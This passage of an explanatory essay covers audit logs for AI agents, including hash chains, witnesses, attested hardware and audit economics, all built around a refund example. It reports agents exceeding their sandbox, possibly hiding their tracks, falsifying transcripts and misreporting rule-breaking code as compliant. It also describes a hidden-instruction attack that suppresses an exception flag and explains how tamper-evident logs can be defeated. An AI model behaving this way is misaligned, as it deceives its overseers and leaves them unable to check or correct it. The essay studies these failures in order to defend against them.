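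The test leaves out the costs that are more likely to deter a company, such as storing the records, protecting the personal data in them and paying someone to read them. It also doesn't measure what the log misses. AEGIS doesn't record calls that bypass the client software it hooks into. In the refund case, it would log the model's request for 400.0, because the harness drops the decimal point afterwards. The log would show the 4,000 only if the payment service's reply stated the amount and the log included it.

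The third tool is for cases where the logs are gone. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, consider a text that several agents wrote together and that someone then copied into an email or report, losing the record of who wrote what. In their method, each agent has a secret key, which software uses to bias the agent's word choice slightly as it writes. An auditor with all the keys can measure which agent's bias best fits each passage. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

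A harder test used transcripts of failed runs in which annotators had marked the agent responsible. When the researchers removed the agents' names, three existing methods of identifying that agent were right in 0% to 4% of cases. With the keys, they were right in 21.5% to 24.5%. Nian, Cao and colleagues call this usable attribution, but the methods still failed to name the right agent more than three times in four. The near-zero baseline isn't very informative either, since a method can hardly name an agent from a transcript without names.

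The results on undamaged transcripts may matter more, because they suggest that a full transcript isn't enough to establish responsibility. With every name and message in place, the existing automatic methods identified the responsible agent in only 35% to 54% of cases, though a patient human might do better. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*. Existing systems may record messages and tool calls, but they don't show together what work remains, which agent is responsible for it and what evidence justifies each change in its status.

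The key method also works only if every agent used the software from the start. Heavy rewriting wears the signal away, and the researchers did not test deliberate forgery. The method identifies the author of a passage, so it would not help in a refund dispute about a number in a payment request.

### Accountability without a full record

Nian and colleagues' definition of accountability includes auditability as a condition, so their claim that accountability is impossible without auditability is true by definition. Testing the claim requires a definition that doesn't mention records, for example, that whoever is responsible for a harm has to compensate the victim or accept a penalty.

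Better-behaved models would not remove the need for accountability in this sense. As Nian and colleagues point out, many failures arise in the tools, outside services and human approvals around a model. In the case of the dropped decimal point, for example, the model's request contained the right amount.

Strict liability is a more serious challenge to the claim. It makes a party pay for certain harms even if the party took reasonable care, and many legal systems apply a version of it to defective products. Suppose a legislature applied it to companies that run payment agents, and one company's agent charged 4,000 to a stranger's bank card. The stranger would have to prove the charge and show that the company's agent made it, but she wouldn't need the transcript, the approval or the payment call as the model wrote it. The rule might improve the company's records, because a company that has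 to pay regardless gains little from a vague log and can use a detailed one to prevent the next error.

But a victim still needs some records under strict liability, though fewer. If the bank's records lead only to an anonymous account, she has nobody to sue. The company's payment also doesn't settle whether the worker behind staff-22 was at fault, and a regulator can't tell from it whether the agent broke the approval rule. So the claim is wrong about compensation, which may need little more than a reliable link between the harm and an organisation, but it is stronger for disciplining a worker or finding a violation.

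An older criticism applies even to a perfect record. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) objected that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Two of the ten limits of transparency they discuss are that disclosure can be useless when nobody has the power to act on it, and that an organisation can hide the important item by releasing everything. A company could score perfectly on every measure above and still give forty million spans to a regulator that has only two analysts to review them and no power to impose a fine.

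This is consistent with Nian and colleagues, who claim only that auditability is necessary for accountability. But it shows how much their formulas leave out, since they measure the record and not whether anyone can read it or act on it.

Ananny and Crawford also recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions connected to it, as well as inside it. Suppose the worker did approve 4,000, but spent only forty seconds on the request because his manager sets an hourly quota for approvals. The trace would contain the forty seconds and the click, and an auditor could correctly conclude that he approved an amount he hadn't checked. Changing the quota might prevent more wrong refunds than adding another field to the log, but the auditor would learn about the quota only by asking how the support team works.

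## How records are lost, altered or forged, and who gains

Most of the gaps described so far were unplanned and came from settings, budgets and crashes. But a missing or false record usually helps someone. If the gateway's log of the refund disappears, the company can no longer show what its harness sent, and a payment service that dropped the decimal point may escape blame.

### Seven ways a record fails

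In this table, an investigator of the 4,000 refund takes whatever log she receives at face value.

| Failure | Example | Property lost | What she wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never collected | The log format has no field for approvals | Completeness | The agent paid without asking anyone |
| Expired | The gateway overwrote its log before anyone noticed the error | Completeness of what remains | The harness sent 400, as its own log states |
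| Suppressed | Someone switched off recording for an hour | Completeness | The agent made no payments in that hour |
| Deleted | Someone removed the entry for a refused approval request | Integrity, and with it completeness | The worker approved at the first request |
| Altered | Someone changed 4,000 to 400 | Integrity | The company ordered the right amount |
| Fabricated | The harness logged an approval that never took place | Truth at entry (and integrity, if someone inserts the entry later) | The worker is to blame |
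| Buried | The entry is one of several million | None | Nothing unusual happened |

An investigator can mistake a gap in a log for proof that nothing happened, although she may notice the gap if she knows what the log should contain. A false entry gives her less reason to keep looking, because it appears to show what happened and often who did it.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, lists removing indicators (the traces of an intrusion) separately from impairing defences, which includes switching off logging. A copy of the log on another machine can restore entries that an intruder deletes, but it cannot restore events that were never recorded because the intruder had already switched off logging.

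Companies often don't know which logs they have until they need them. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes investigating "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without their employer's approval. Her team has repeatedly asked clients for logs and been told three days later that the client couldn't find them or had never stored them. Firewall records of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when, but they are likely to disappear first. A client whose firewall has already overwritten them may conclude that no data left.

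People can suppress telemetry for petty reasons. *Internal Staff Strips Vietnamese Business Process Outsourcing Firm's Security Monitoring System* (2026), a case study by the incident-response company Blackpanda, describes insiders who spent weeks deleting alert rules and operational data to hide their job hunting. This is a vendor's own account and deserves some caution, but if it is right, the deletions also left the employer unable to see much more serious activity.

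An outsider can also suppress a record without touching the logging software. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing agents, gives the example of an agent that checks invoices and flags exceptions. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent leave out a flag it should have raised, so the exception log is incomplete even though nobody has edited it. The same note would tend to mislead a second agent from the same model family, so the protocol calls for an outside firm that uses a different vendor's model. If an operator later edits the log, the protocol counts that as a separate fault, which cryptographic protection can expose.

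An agent can produce a false record without intending to deceive. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes an experiment in which a researcher pressed an agent to delete an email it had no tool to delete. The agent reset its local mail program and reported the problem solved, but the email was still in the online inbox.

When a real violation is buried under false alarms, it is harder to blame anyone, because more monitoring can cause the problem. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a million records a day, and two analysts can each review 200 flags a day. They will see about 400 of 10,000 flags, so a real violation among them has roughly a 4% chance of reaching a person that day. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) makes the point more generally with an economic model in which partial investment in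 AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence when human review is scarce. Under those conditions, a monitor's false positive rate matters as much as its detection rate.

### Why defenders and thieves both want the logs

After a suspected break-in, defenders go to the logs first. An intruder with a stolen password may leave every system working normally, so inspecting the machines may reveal nothing about what happened last month. The logs may show which accounts the intruder used and what he read, which the company needs to know before deciding whom to notify. Because logs expire, defenders have reason to copy them before doing anything else.

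Sometimes a third party holds the useful log. For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public reports of urlquery, a service that opens submitted links and records what happens. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents and linked at least some of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. The reports showed agents using the service by 6 March 2026, at least two months before the incidents then known to the public.

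Thieves target logs because they contain what people typed and what programs sent, which can include passwords, access keys and personal data. In 2023, intruders at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, took browser recordings that customers had sent to its support staff. Some recordings contained session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in, and the intruders used these tokens to take over sessions at five customers.

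Agent transcripts are likely to be even more attractive to thieves. A full transcript of the refund run contains the customer's complaint, address and order history and, if the harness was built carelessly, the key to the payment service. An auditor needs the full text to settle the amount, but it is also what a thief would most like to steal. An operator can reduce this conflict by keeping keys out of the model's input, since no auditor needs to read a working key.

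### The outside intruder and the premium log

When a record is missing, an outside intruder can keep reading data for longer before anyone notices, and may be able to return if nobody can work out how they got in.

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email in the cloud accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. In *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, described the group as affiliated with China. Storm-0558 had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016 and could use it to forge the tokens that let a user into a mailbox. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

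The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. In mid-June, its security staff received alerts from a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for MailItemsAccessed, a log that records access to messages in a mailbox. Microsoft supplied this log only to customers who paid for its premium audit service, as the State Department did. A customer on a cheaper licence could have had the same intruder in its mailboxes without having this log to search. Its administrators might have seen no signs of tampering in the records they had and reasonably thought that all was well. After the intrusion, Microsoft agreed to give more customers these logs at no extra charge.

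MailItemsAccessed records showed that someone was reading the mail, but not how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft's probable explanation, published in September 2023, was that a 2021 crash report had accidentally included the key, the report had moved to the corporate network, and Storm-0558 had taken it through an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that, because of its retention policies, it had no logs showing the theft. It later failed to find any crash report containing the key. The Board recorded that Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the group obtained the key.

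Storm-0558 may have had two years to use the key or only weeks, depending on whether it stole the key in 2021 or 2023. Because Microsoft did not know how the key was stolen, it had to strengthen several parts of its system instead of fixing the one that had failed.

Microsoft accidentally lost some of its customers' security logs in September 2024. From 2 to 19 September, a bug in one of its internal monitoring programs stopped some log data from being uploaded, leaving gaps in products that included sign-in records and Sentinel, its security monitoring service. Microsoft told customers that the cause was not a security breach. The services themselves kept running, so customers had little reason to suspect a problem. An intruder active in those weeks would have benefited without doing anything to the logs, and an investigator who later found the gap could easily have blamed the intruder for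 it.

### Agents working for a score

An AI agent has an incentive to alter its records if they affect the score that its training or task has led it to pursue. For example, if a scoring program accepts an answer only when the transcript shows that the agent solved the problem legitimately, the agent can raise its score by doctoring the transcript as well as by solving the problem. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses a formal model of large populations of interacting agents to conclude that a more credible check on where an answer came from gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence. The safety organisation Redwood Research found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

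Putting the log out of an agent's reach doesn't remove its incentive to mislead. In the experiments described in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the researchers recorded every action outside the agents' containers, so the agents could not tamper with the log. Some of the agents' reports still described rule-breaking code as compliant. The researchers caught this by using the outside record, but a manager who read only the reports would have missed it.

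METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has published the broadest collection of such behaviour. Its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its permitted scope and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if companies had applied it.

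That conclusion is only partly reassuring, because of how METR found the cases. It took 18 from its own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. An agent that had erased its record would have been unlikely to appear in any of these sources. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The 44 cases are good evidence that agents sometimes hide what they do, but they don't show how often agents do so or succeed.

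In October 2026 the forensics company Asymmetric Security published *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), about a case where some of the records were gone. The investigators spent 48 hours studying public traces of OpenAI agents that had been active between March and September. The agents seemed to have started with research tasks, such as finding Australian prescription statistics. When they had trouble retrieving the data, they used outside web services to get around the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment in which they ran. They also looked for exposed configuration files and reached websites that were still being tested. As far as the investigators knew, the data from these test sites was already public.

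Press reports put the number of affected organisations at 55 but disagreed about what had happened to them. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, wrote that the agents had accessed data from 55 websites. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) said the agents had "probed" 55 websites, the word Majid and colleagues use for the wider set in their detailed account. A probe can be a failed request, so 55 is not a count of successful break-ins. Smalley also noted that no outside expert had confirmed the findings.

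Majid and colleagues couldn't rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data, because some records were missing. From 14 June the agents began opening private accounts on urlquery, which hid searches that outsiders could otherwise have read. They also passed some data through a notification service whose messages expire after 12 hours by default, and one of their temporary mailboxes was set to delete itself after 48 hours.

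None of this proves that the agents meant to hide. An agent may open an account because it offers more features, or use a notification service because its own tools can't download a file. Short-lived messages then disappear whatever the agent intended. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* describes a cover-up in its headline but reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether it was deliberate. The investigators thought that the agents' chains of thought might help settle the question. These would be worth checking, although a chain of thought is the agent's own account and could omit or misrepresent the reason. OpenAI, which holds the chains of thought, had acknowledged in August that its models sometimes tried, without success, to erase or modify their activity logs in internal tests.

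### Operators and providers

An operator facing liability can keep fewer records, which is less conspicuous than forging them. If the refund company never stores what its approval screen displays, nobody can prove that the screen was misleading. A short retention period has a similar effect and looks like an ordinary effort to save money or protect privacy. Wityak has seen records hurt some companies that documented their need for a security control, never installed it, and then fared worse with regulators and insurers.

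Keeping no records is still a poor strategy for most operators. Wityak says that regulators cite companies that can't produce evidence for why they lacked a control, and she advises clients to record why they postponed a fix and what protects them in the meantime. The refund company also wants its 3,600 back, and if the harness worked correctly, it needs detailed logs to show that the payment service caused the error. But the company has to decide what to record before it knows whether the records will help or hurt it, and once it knows, it may alter or withhold them. Courts have dealt with disputed company records of this kind.

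A provider stands to lose customers and reputation across its whole business, and it often controls both the transcripts and the public account of what they contain. A gap in Microsoft's logs allowed it to publish a plausible but unsupported explanation about the crash report. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft admitted to it in November 2023 that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after repeated questions. The public could therefore believe the unsupported explanation for six months without anyone having to forge a log.

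OpenAI has faced similar criticism. Smalley reports that OpenAI learned in mid-August 2026 that its agents had breached Australia's Medicare health programme, but didn't publicise this until the prime minister had told reporters. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a Reuters report, based on four unnamed people, that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted efforts to widen an internal investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison thought a cover-up would make no sense, since the evidence was already on dozens of public websites. That is a fair point about hiding the whole incident, but a company can still gain from a narrow investigation, because outsiders can't read its transcripts and may never learn how far the activity went.

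Voluntary disclosure also gives providers an incentive to disclose less. Of METR's 24 incidents from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI post. A careless reader could conclude that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often, when Anthropic may just have published more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR instead urges companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to complete transcripts. This would make a provider's reputation depend less on how much it chooses to reveal.

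### When more audits mean better hiding

Checking more often could make records worse if parties hide violations because someone might check. Joshua Gans and Richard Holden examine this possibility in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (number 35878, October 2026). In their model, as summarised in Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can follow the rules or break them, and if it breaks them, it can put effort into making the violation harder to detect. More frequent audits lead some agents to obey but give those that still break the rules more reason to hide it.

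An agent that can hide violations may gain from breaking a rule it would otherwise obey. To illustrate with numbers that don't come from the paper, suppose a violation is worth 1 to the agent, the penalty is 10, and the provider audits 20% of runs. If the agent can't hide the violation, its expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it expects to lose 1 overall and obeys. If 60% of audits would miss the violation, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.8, and the agent expects to gain 0.2 by breaking the rule.

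To see both effects at once, suppose that hiding costs the agent 0.5 and that a violation is worth 1 to half of the agents and 3 to the rest. These are the expected gains from breaking the rule, and an agent that obeys gets 0:

| Value of the violation | 5% audits, open | 5% audits, hidden | 20% audits, open | 20% audits, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1 | 1.7 |

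When the provider audits 5% of runs, every agent breaks the rule openly and every audit finds a violation. When it audits 20%, half of the agents obey. The others break the rule and hide it, and audits of their runs detect the violation only 40% of the time. One audit in five therefore finds a violation, so a manager may think that 20% of agents are breaking the rule when 50% are. The extra audits halve the violations but make the audit results a less accurate measure of how many remain.

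In the model, even rare random audits can deter every agent under three conditions. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not learn before acting whether the provider will audit it, and the provider must be able to set a large enough penalty. With the figures above, a provider that audits 1% of runs could deter a violation worth 1 with a penalty above 100, or above 250 if 60% of audits miss the violation. If the agent can easily erase all the evidence, no penalty is large enough. This is a good reason to spend money on records the agent can't reach before spending it on more audits.

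Gans and Holden derived this result theoretically and did not test it on deployed agents. A "penalty" for an AI agent is a term in its objective, so the prediction depends on whether training has made the agent respond to incentives roughly as their model assumes. Some evidence suggests that it can. *Deviant Machines* (2026) connects agents' behaviour with restrictive deterrence, the criminological term for offenders' responding to punishment by changing how they offend. It cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised for "bad thoughts" hid their intent and continued to misbehave. That experiment changed what training punished, not how often anyone ran an audit, so it supports Gans and Holden's prediction about concealment better than their prediction about deterrence.

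A provider can also make violations less attractive. Gans and Holden consider a task that can't be solved, where the agent gets credit only for completing it. An agent that stops gets 0, while one that cheats gets 1 if nobody notices and 0 if somebody does, so cheating never leaves the agent worse off. If the provider gives 0.5 for recognising that the task is impossible, cheating has the higher expected score only if the agent has more than a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

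## How tamper-evident logs work and what they cannot prove

The simplest way to keep a log out of an agent's reach is to store it on a machine where the agent has no account. This protects the log from a misbehaving agent and from an intruder who controls only the agent's machine. It doesn't protect the log from the log machine's administrator, who can rewrite anything stored there.

Write-once storage can stop even an administrator from deleting a log until a set retention period ends. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends it for logs that matter for compliance. AWS's storage service has a "compliance mode" that applies this restriction to everyone. But the company keeping the logs still chooses what to store. It could also edit a copy of a log and give that to an auditor, who can't tell from the copy alone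 whether it matches the original.

Cryptography can reveal that a copy of a log has been altered, but it can't stop anyone from deleting the log, as Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in the 1990s in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. To prevent deletion, they recommended write-once disks or paper, and they mentioned that Cliff Stoll had once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

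### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint stored with each record also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose output is 64 characters long. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose instead that each record already has a two-digit fingerprint, and that H(a, b) is the last two digits of 3a + 7b. This toy function offers no security, but it shows how the links work. Here is a chain of three records from the refund:

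```
start                                            00
approval request (33)   3×0  + 7×33 = 231   →   31
approval (81)           3×31 + 7×81 = 660   →   60
payment (58)            3×60 + 7×58 = 586   →   86
```

The last value, 86, is the head of the chain. If an administrator edits the approval so that its fingerprint becomes 82, the second link should be 67, but the log still contains 60. Anyone who recomputes the chain will notice the mismatch. The chain therefore reveals accidental damage, as well as edits to a record that leave the rest of the log unchanged.

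Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on a synthetic log of 10,000 agent actions. They edited or deleted a record at ten positions, and the chain exposed the change at nine. It missed the change to the last record, which has no later link to check it against. The 90% detection rate reflects the choice of positions more than the strength of the chain, because only one of the 10,000 records has this weakness.

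More seriously, the simulated tamperer did not recompute the later links. An administrator who recomputes them gets 31, 67 and 07, a chain that passes every check.

### Keys that the machine erases

Log entries can be linked with message authentication codes, which are fingerprints that only someone with a secret key can produce. An administrator without the key can't edit an entry and then recompute the links to hide the change. But the machine that writes the log needs the key, so an intruder who takes over the machine can read the key.

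Schneier and Kelsey solved this by changing the key after every record. The logging machine begins with a key A(0), which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each record j it does the following:

1. It computes the chain value h(j).
2. It computes a code for h(j) with the current key, A(j).
3. It computes the next key, A(j+1) = H(A(j)), and erases A(j).

A hash function can't be reversed, so an intruder who arrives just after record 500 finds A(501) but can't use it to compute A(500). He can delete the first 500 records but can't write convincing replacements. Nor can he remove the last ten and add a false closing entry, because that entry would need a key the logging machine has already erased. The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can compute every key and check the log the next time the two machines are in contact. The scheme also encrypts each record under a key derived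 from A(j), so the intruder can't read about the agent's earlier actions.

Bellare and Yee (2001) treated the idea more formally. They defined message authentication with forward security, which means that the authentication of past messages stays secure after a break-in, and applied it to access logs.

Forward security protects only what the machine wrote before the break-in. Afterward, the intruder can make it write anything. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list post in which Kelsey gave the same caveat, that these logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

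The scheme also gives little protection against a dishonest operator. A company that runs both machines has A(0) and can rebuild the whole log. If it gives A(0) to a customer so she can check the log, she can forge records too.

### Signatures

The company signs the head of its log with a private key. Anyone can check that digital signature with the matching public key, but cannot use the public key to forge one. A customer who holds a signed head can show a court that the company committed to that version of the log. Kelsey thought his scheme became far more practical when Jason Holt later extended it to use signatures.

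A signed record can still be false. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a system that seals the records of a whole agent run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in an append-only log. He acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. A company that holds the key can therefore falsify its own log, although the signature still protects the log against everyone else.

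### A Merkle tree of eight records

Proving that one record belongs to a chain can be slow, because it requires following every link from that record to the head. A Merkle tree avoids this by arranging the hashes in pairs. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapts Merkle trees to logs that keep growing and whose keeper may be dishonest.

Take eight records from the refund run: the customer's complaint, the order lookup, the model call that requested approval, the approval request, the approval, the model call that ordered the payment, the payment, and the reply to the customer. With the same toy function, each number below is the hash of the two beneath it:

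```
                        54
            17                      29
      51          52          25          22
   12    45    07    33    81    26    58    64
   r1    r2    r3    r4    r5    r6    r7    r8
```

For example, 12 and 45 give 3×12 + 7×45 = 351, so the number above them is 51. At the top, 17 and 29 give 3×17 + 7×29 = 254, so the root is 54. Changing any record changes the numbers above it, including the root.

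Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to know whether the payment record, r7, is in the log. The company gives her the record and three hashes: 64, 25 and 17. She computes the record's own fingerprint, 58, and works upward:

```
58 and 64:   3×58 + 7×64 = 622   →   22
25 and 22:   3×25 + 7×22 = 229   →   29
17 and 29:   3×17 + 7×29 = 254   →   54
```

The result matches the root, so the record is in the log. If someone had changed the payment from 4,000 to 400 and its fingerprint had become 71, she would have computed 65 instead. She never sees the other seven records, which is useful when they concern other people.

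Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A million records is about twenty doublings, so the proof needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach measured an average proof of 3,100 bytes for a log of 80 million records, in a version that stored extra information at each node. A hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

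Storing extra information in the tree lets a company prove that its search results are complete. Suppose each node also stores the largest payment beneath it. An auditor who asks for every refund above 500 can skip any branch whose maximum is lower, and the company can't hide a large refund without changing the root. But the search covers only logged amounts, so if the harness sent a refund of 4,000 and logged it as 400, the refund won't appear in the results.

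### Consistency proofs and Certificate Transparency

An inclusion proof concerns one version of the log. To show that a newer version only added records, the company needs a consistency proof. Suppose the auditor stored a root of 17 when the log had four records. The log now has eight records and a root of 54. The company sends her the single hash 29, and she checks that 17 and 29 give 54. This shows that the first four records have not changed. Other log sizes can need a few more hashes, but the proofs stay small. In Crosby and Wallach's tests, they grew only from 1,200 to 2,500 bytes as the distance between the two versions rose from about two records to two million.

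A dishonest company can still keep two logs. It could show a customer a version in which it paid 4,000 and a regulator one in which it paid 400. Each would receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs for the version they were shown. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes an audit log for agents' actions, says consistency proofs guarantee that a log has not split in this way, but that is true only if readers compare what they have received.

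Certificate Transparency, the largest system of this kind, makes the comparison possible. Websites prove their identity with certificates from a few hundred authorities, and an authority that issues one to the wrong person lets that person impersonate the site. Under Certificate Transparency, certificates go into public Merkle-tree logs, where site owners can look for ones they never requested. Each log regularly publishes a signed tree head with the number of records and the tree's root. If two readers hold signed heads with the same number of records but different roots, they have proof that the log's operator cheated. If the numbers differ, they can ask for a proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, called a consistency proof, which the operator can't produce if the two logs conflict.

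Readers have to exchange heads for this to work. Crosby and Wallach suggest that everyone who adds a record should immediately pass the resulting head to several auditors, at least one of whom has to be honest. They also insist that somebody run the checks. If a log's keeper knows that nobody will examine a particular head, it can tamper with everything that head covers.

Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same weakness when they created a second version of their test log. Checking the hash chain and the Merkle tree did not reveal it, because each version was internally consistent. The researchers detected it only by comparing the roots with ones they had published on a blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers.

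### The deleted Tuesday

Halo-record, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, applies these ideas to AI agents. It runs inside an agent and writes one record for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. According to the *halo-record* page on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, the package puts each record into a standard form, adds the previous record's hash and computes a SHA-256 hash of the result. There is no secret key, so any customer can check the chain without the vendor's permission, but the vendor can recompute it just as easily.

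Suppose the wrong refund happened on a Tuesday, and the company deletes that day's records, links Wednesday's first record to Monday's last and recomputes every later hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (August 2026), which uses an "embarrassing Tuesday" as its example, notes that the shortened chain remains consistent. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a similar logging library, reports about 44,600 chained records a second on one processor core, so recomputing the hashes for a million records would take less than half a minute.

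Halo-record's answer is a witness, a party outside the company's control that periodically stores the number of records and the head of the chain. With invented numbers, the witness might hold this:

| End of | Records | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10,000 | 3f… |
| Tuesday | 12,500 | b8… |
| Wednesday | 14,800 | 71… |

After the deletion, the company's log has only 12,300 records at the end of Wednesday, and its head differs from the witness's. The company can't repair this by inventing 2,500 harmless records for Tuesday, because the invented records would have to produce the head b8…. The witness learns nothing about the customers, since it never receives the records.

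The witness has to be independent of the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that a log the operator controls may reveal tampering but still requires trust in the operator. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, so he has an interest in telling companies they need one, but the argument for an outside party is sound. He told Help Net Security that vendors adopt such logs because they help close sales, and that most users so far were engineers and security researchers trying out the software.

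A witness can't prove that a log is complete, although PyPI's page says it can. It can show that the records covered by its last fingerprint still exist, but not that the agent recorded every event or that nobody removed a record before the fingerprint was taken. If the company sends a fingerprint each midnight and deletes the payment record at noon on Tuesday, before any fingerprint covers it, the witness will store a valid fingerprint of the altered log.

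More frequent fingerprints leave less time to tamper with records unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that placing one fingerprint per 100 records on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 for 100,000 records. At one record a second, someone would have 100 seconds to tamper unnoticed. A fingerprint for every ten records would cut that to ten seconds and raise the cost to about $23. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the prices, so the dollar figures could change considerably. An operator might also delay sending fingerprints, so somebody has to watch for late ones.

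A blockchain is most useful to parties that have not agreed on a witness in advance. The refund company and the payment service already have a contract and could name a witness in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that an ordinary transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler in such cases, though they didn't test either.

A hash also can't replace the record it was computed from. Halo-record stores a hash and a redacted summary of a tool call's arguments, so an auditor who needs the refund amount may have to get the original request elsewhere and use the hash to check it. If every copy of the request is gone, the hash can confirm that there was a request but can't supply its contents.

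### Trusted hardware

An auditor may also want to know which program wrote the log. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor designed to prevent anyone, even the machine's administrator, from reading or changing a program while it runs. When the program loads, the processor computes a hash of it. In remote attestation, the processor signs this hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of a published version of the program.

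If they match and the hardware is sound, she knows that the company ran the published version, but not that the program is correct. A published harness that drops decimal points would still pass attestation. The program also depends on outside input, so an attested recorder will log a false amount if it receives one from an unprotected approval screen.

Attestation could still help with missing records. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, as future work, running the tool gateway in a trusted execution environment. An auditor could then check that the gateway's recording code was intact without having to trust the operator. For the refund agent, the benefit would be greatest if the payment key existed only inside the gateway. An agent with shell access could no longer read the key from a file and contact the payment service directly, so it could pay only through the gateway, which keeps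 the log.

Someone who steals an attestation key can vouch for any program. Programs can leak secrets through side channels, such as the time an operation takes or the traces it leaves in shared parts of the processor. In 2018, researchers used a side-channel attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Crosby and Wallach note that designs based on trusted hardware have to withstand an attacker with complete physical access, and a company that runs its own servers has that access.

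An operator may also be able to restart a protected program with an old copy of its log. Hardware with its own append-only memory can prevent this. *Right to History* reports that one such design added only about 4% overhead to a protocol that keeps replicated computers in agreement.

### What the protection misses in the refund case

The table compares three kinds of check on the refund log. It assumes that the witness took a fingerprint before anyone changed the log and that the payment service's own records are accurate.

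| What happened | Hash chain held by the company | Chain with an outside witness | Comparison with the payment service's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator changed the payment from 4,000 to 400 and resealed the chain | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| An administrator removed a refused approval request and resealed the chain | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| The harness sent 4,000 but logged 400 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
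| The harness sent the payment but never logged it | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The harness never logged the worker's approval | Missed | Missed | Missed |

If the harness logs a payment of 4,000 as 400, the company can prove two years later, with about twenty hashes, that the entry has not changed since the day of the payment. A judge who hears that the log is "cryptographically verified" may give the false entry more weight than the same entry in an ordinary text file.

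The chain links each record to the one written before it, so a missing approval leaves no gap. The payment record directly follows the order lookup, and all the hashes match. In ten test scenarios, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system recorded every expected model call and every expected call through the Model Context Protocol, and it rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried. But it captured only 65% of the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for, because it had no way to record the rest, and its seals were just as valid for the incomplete records.

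### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and the other side's log

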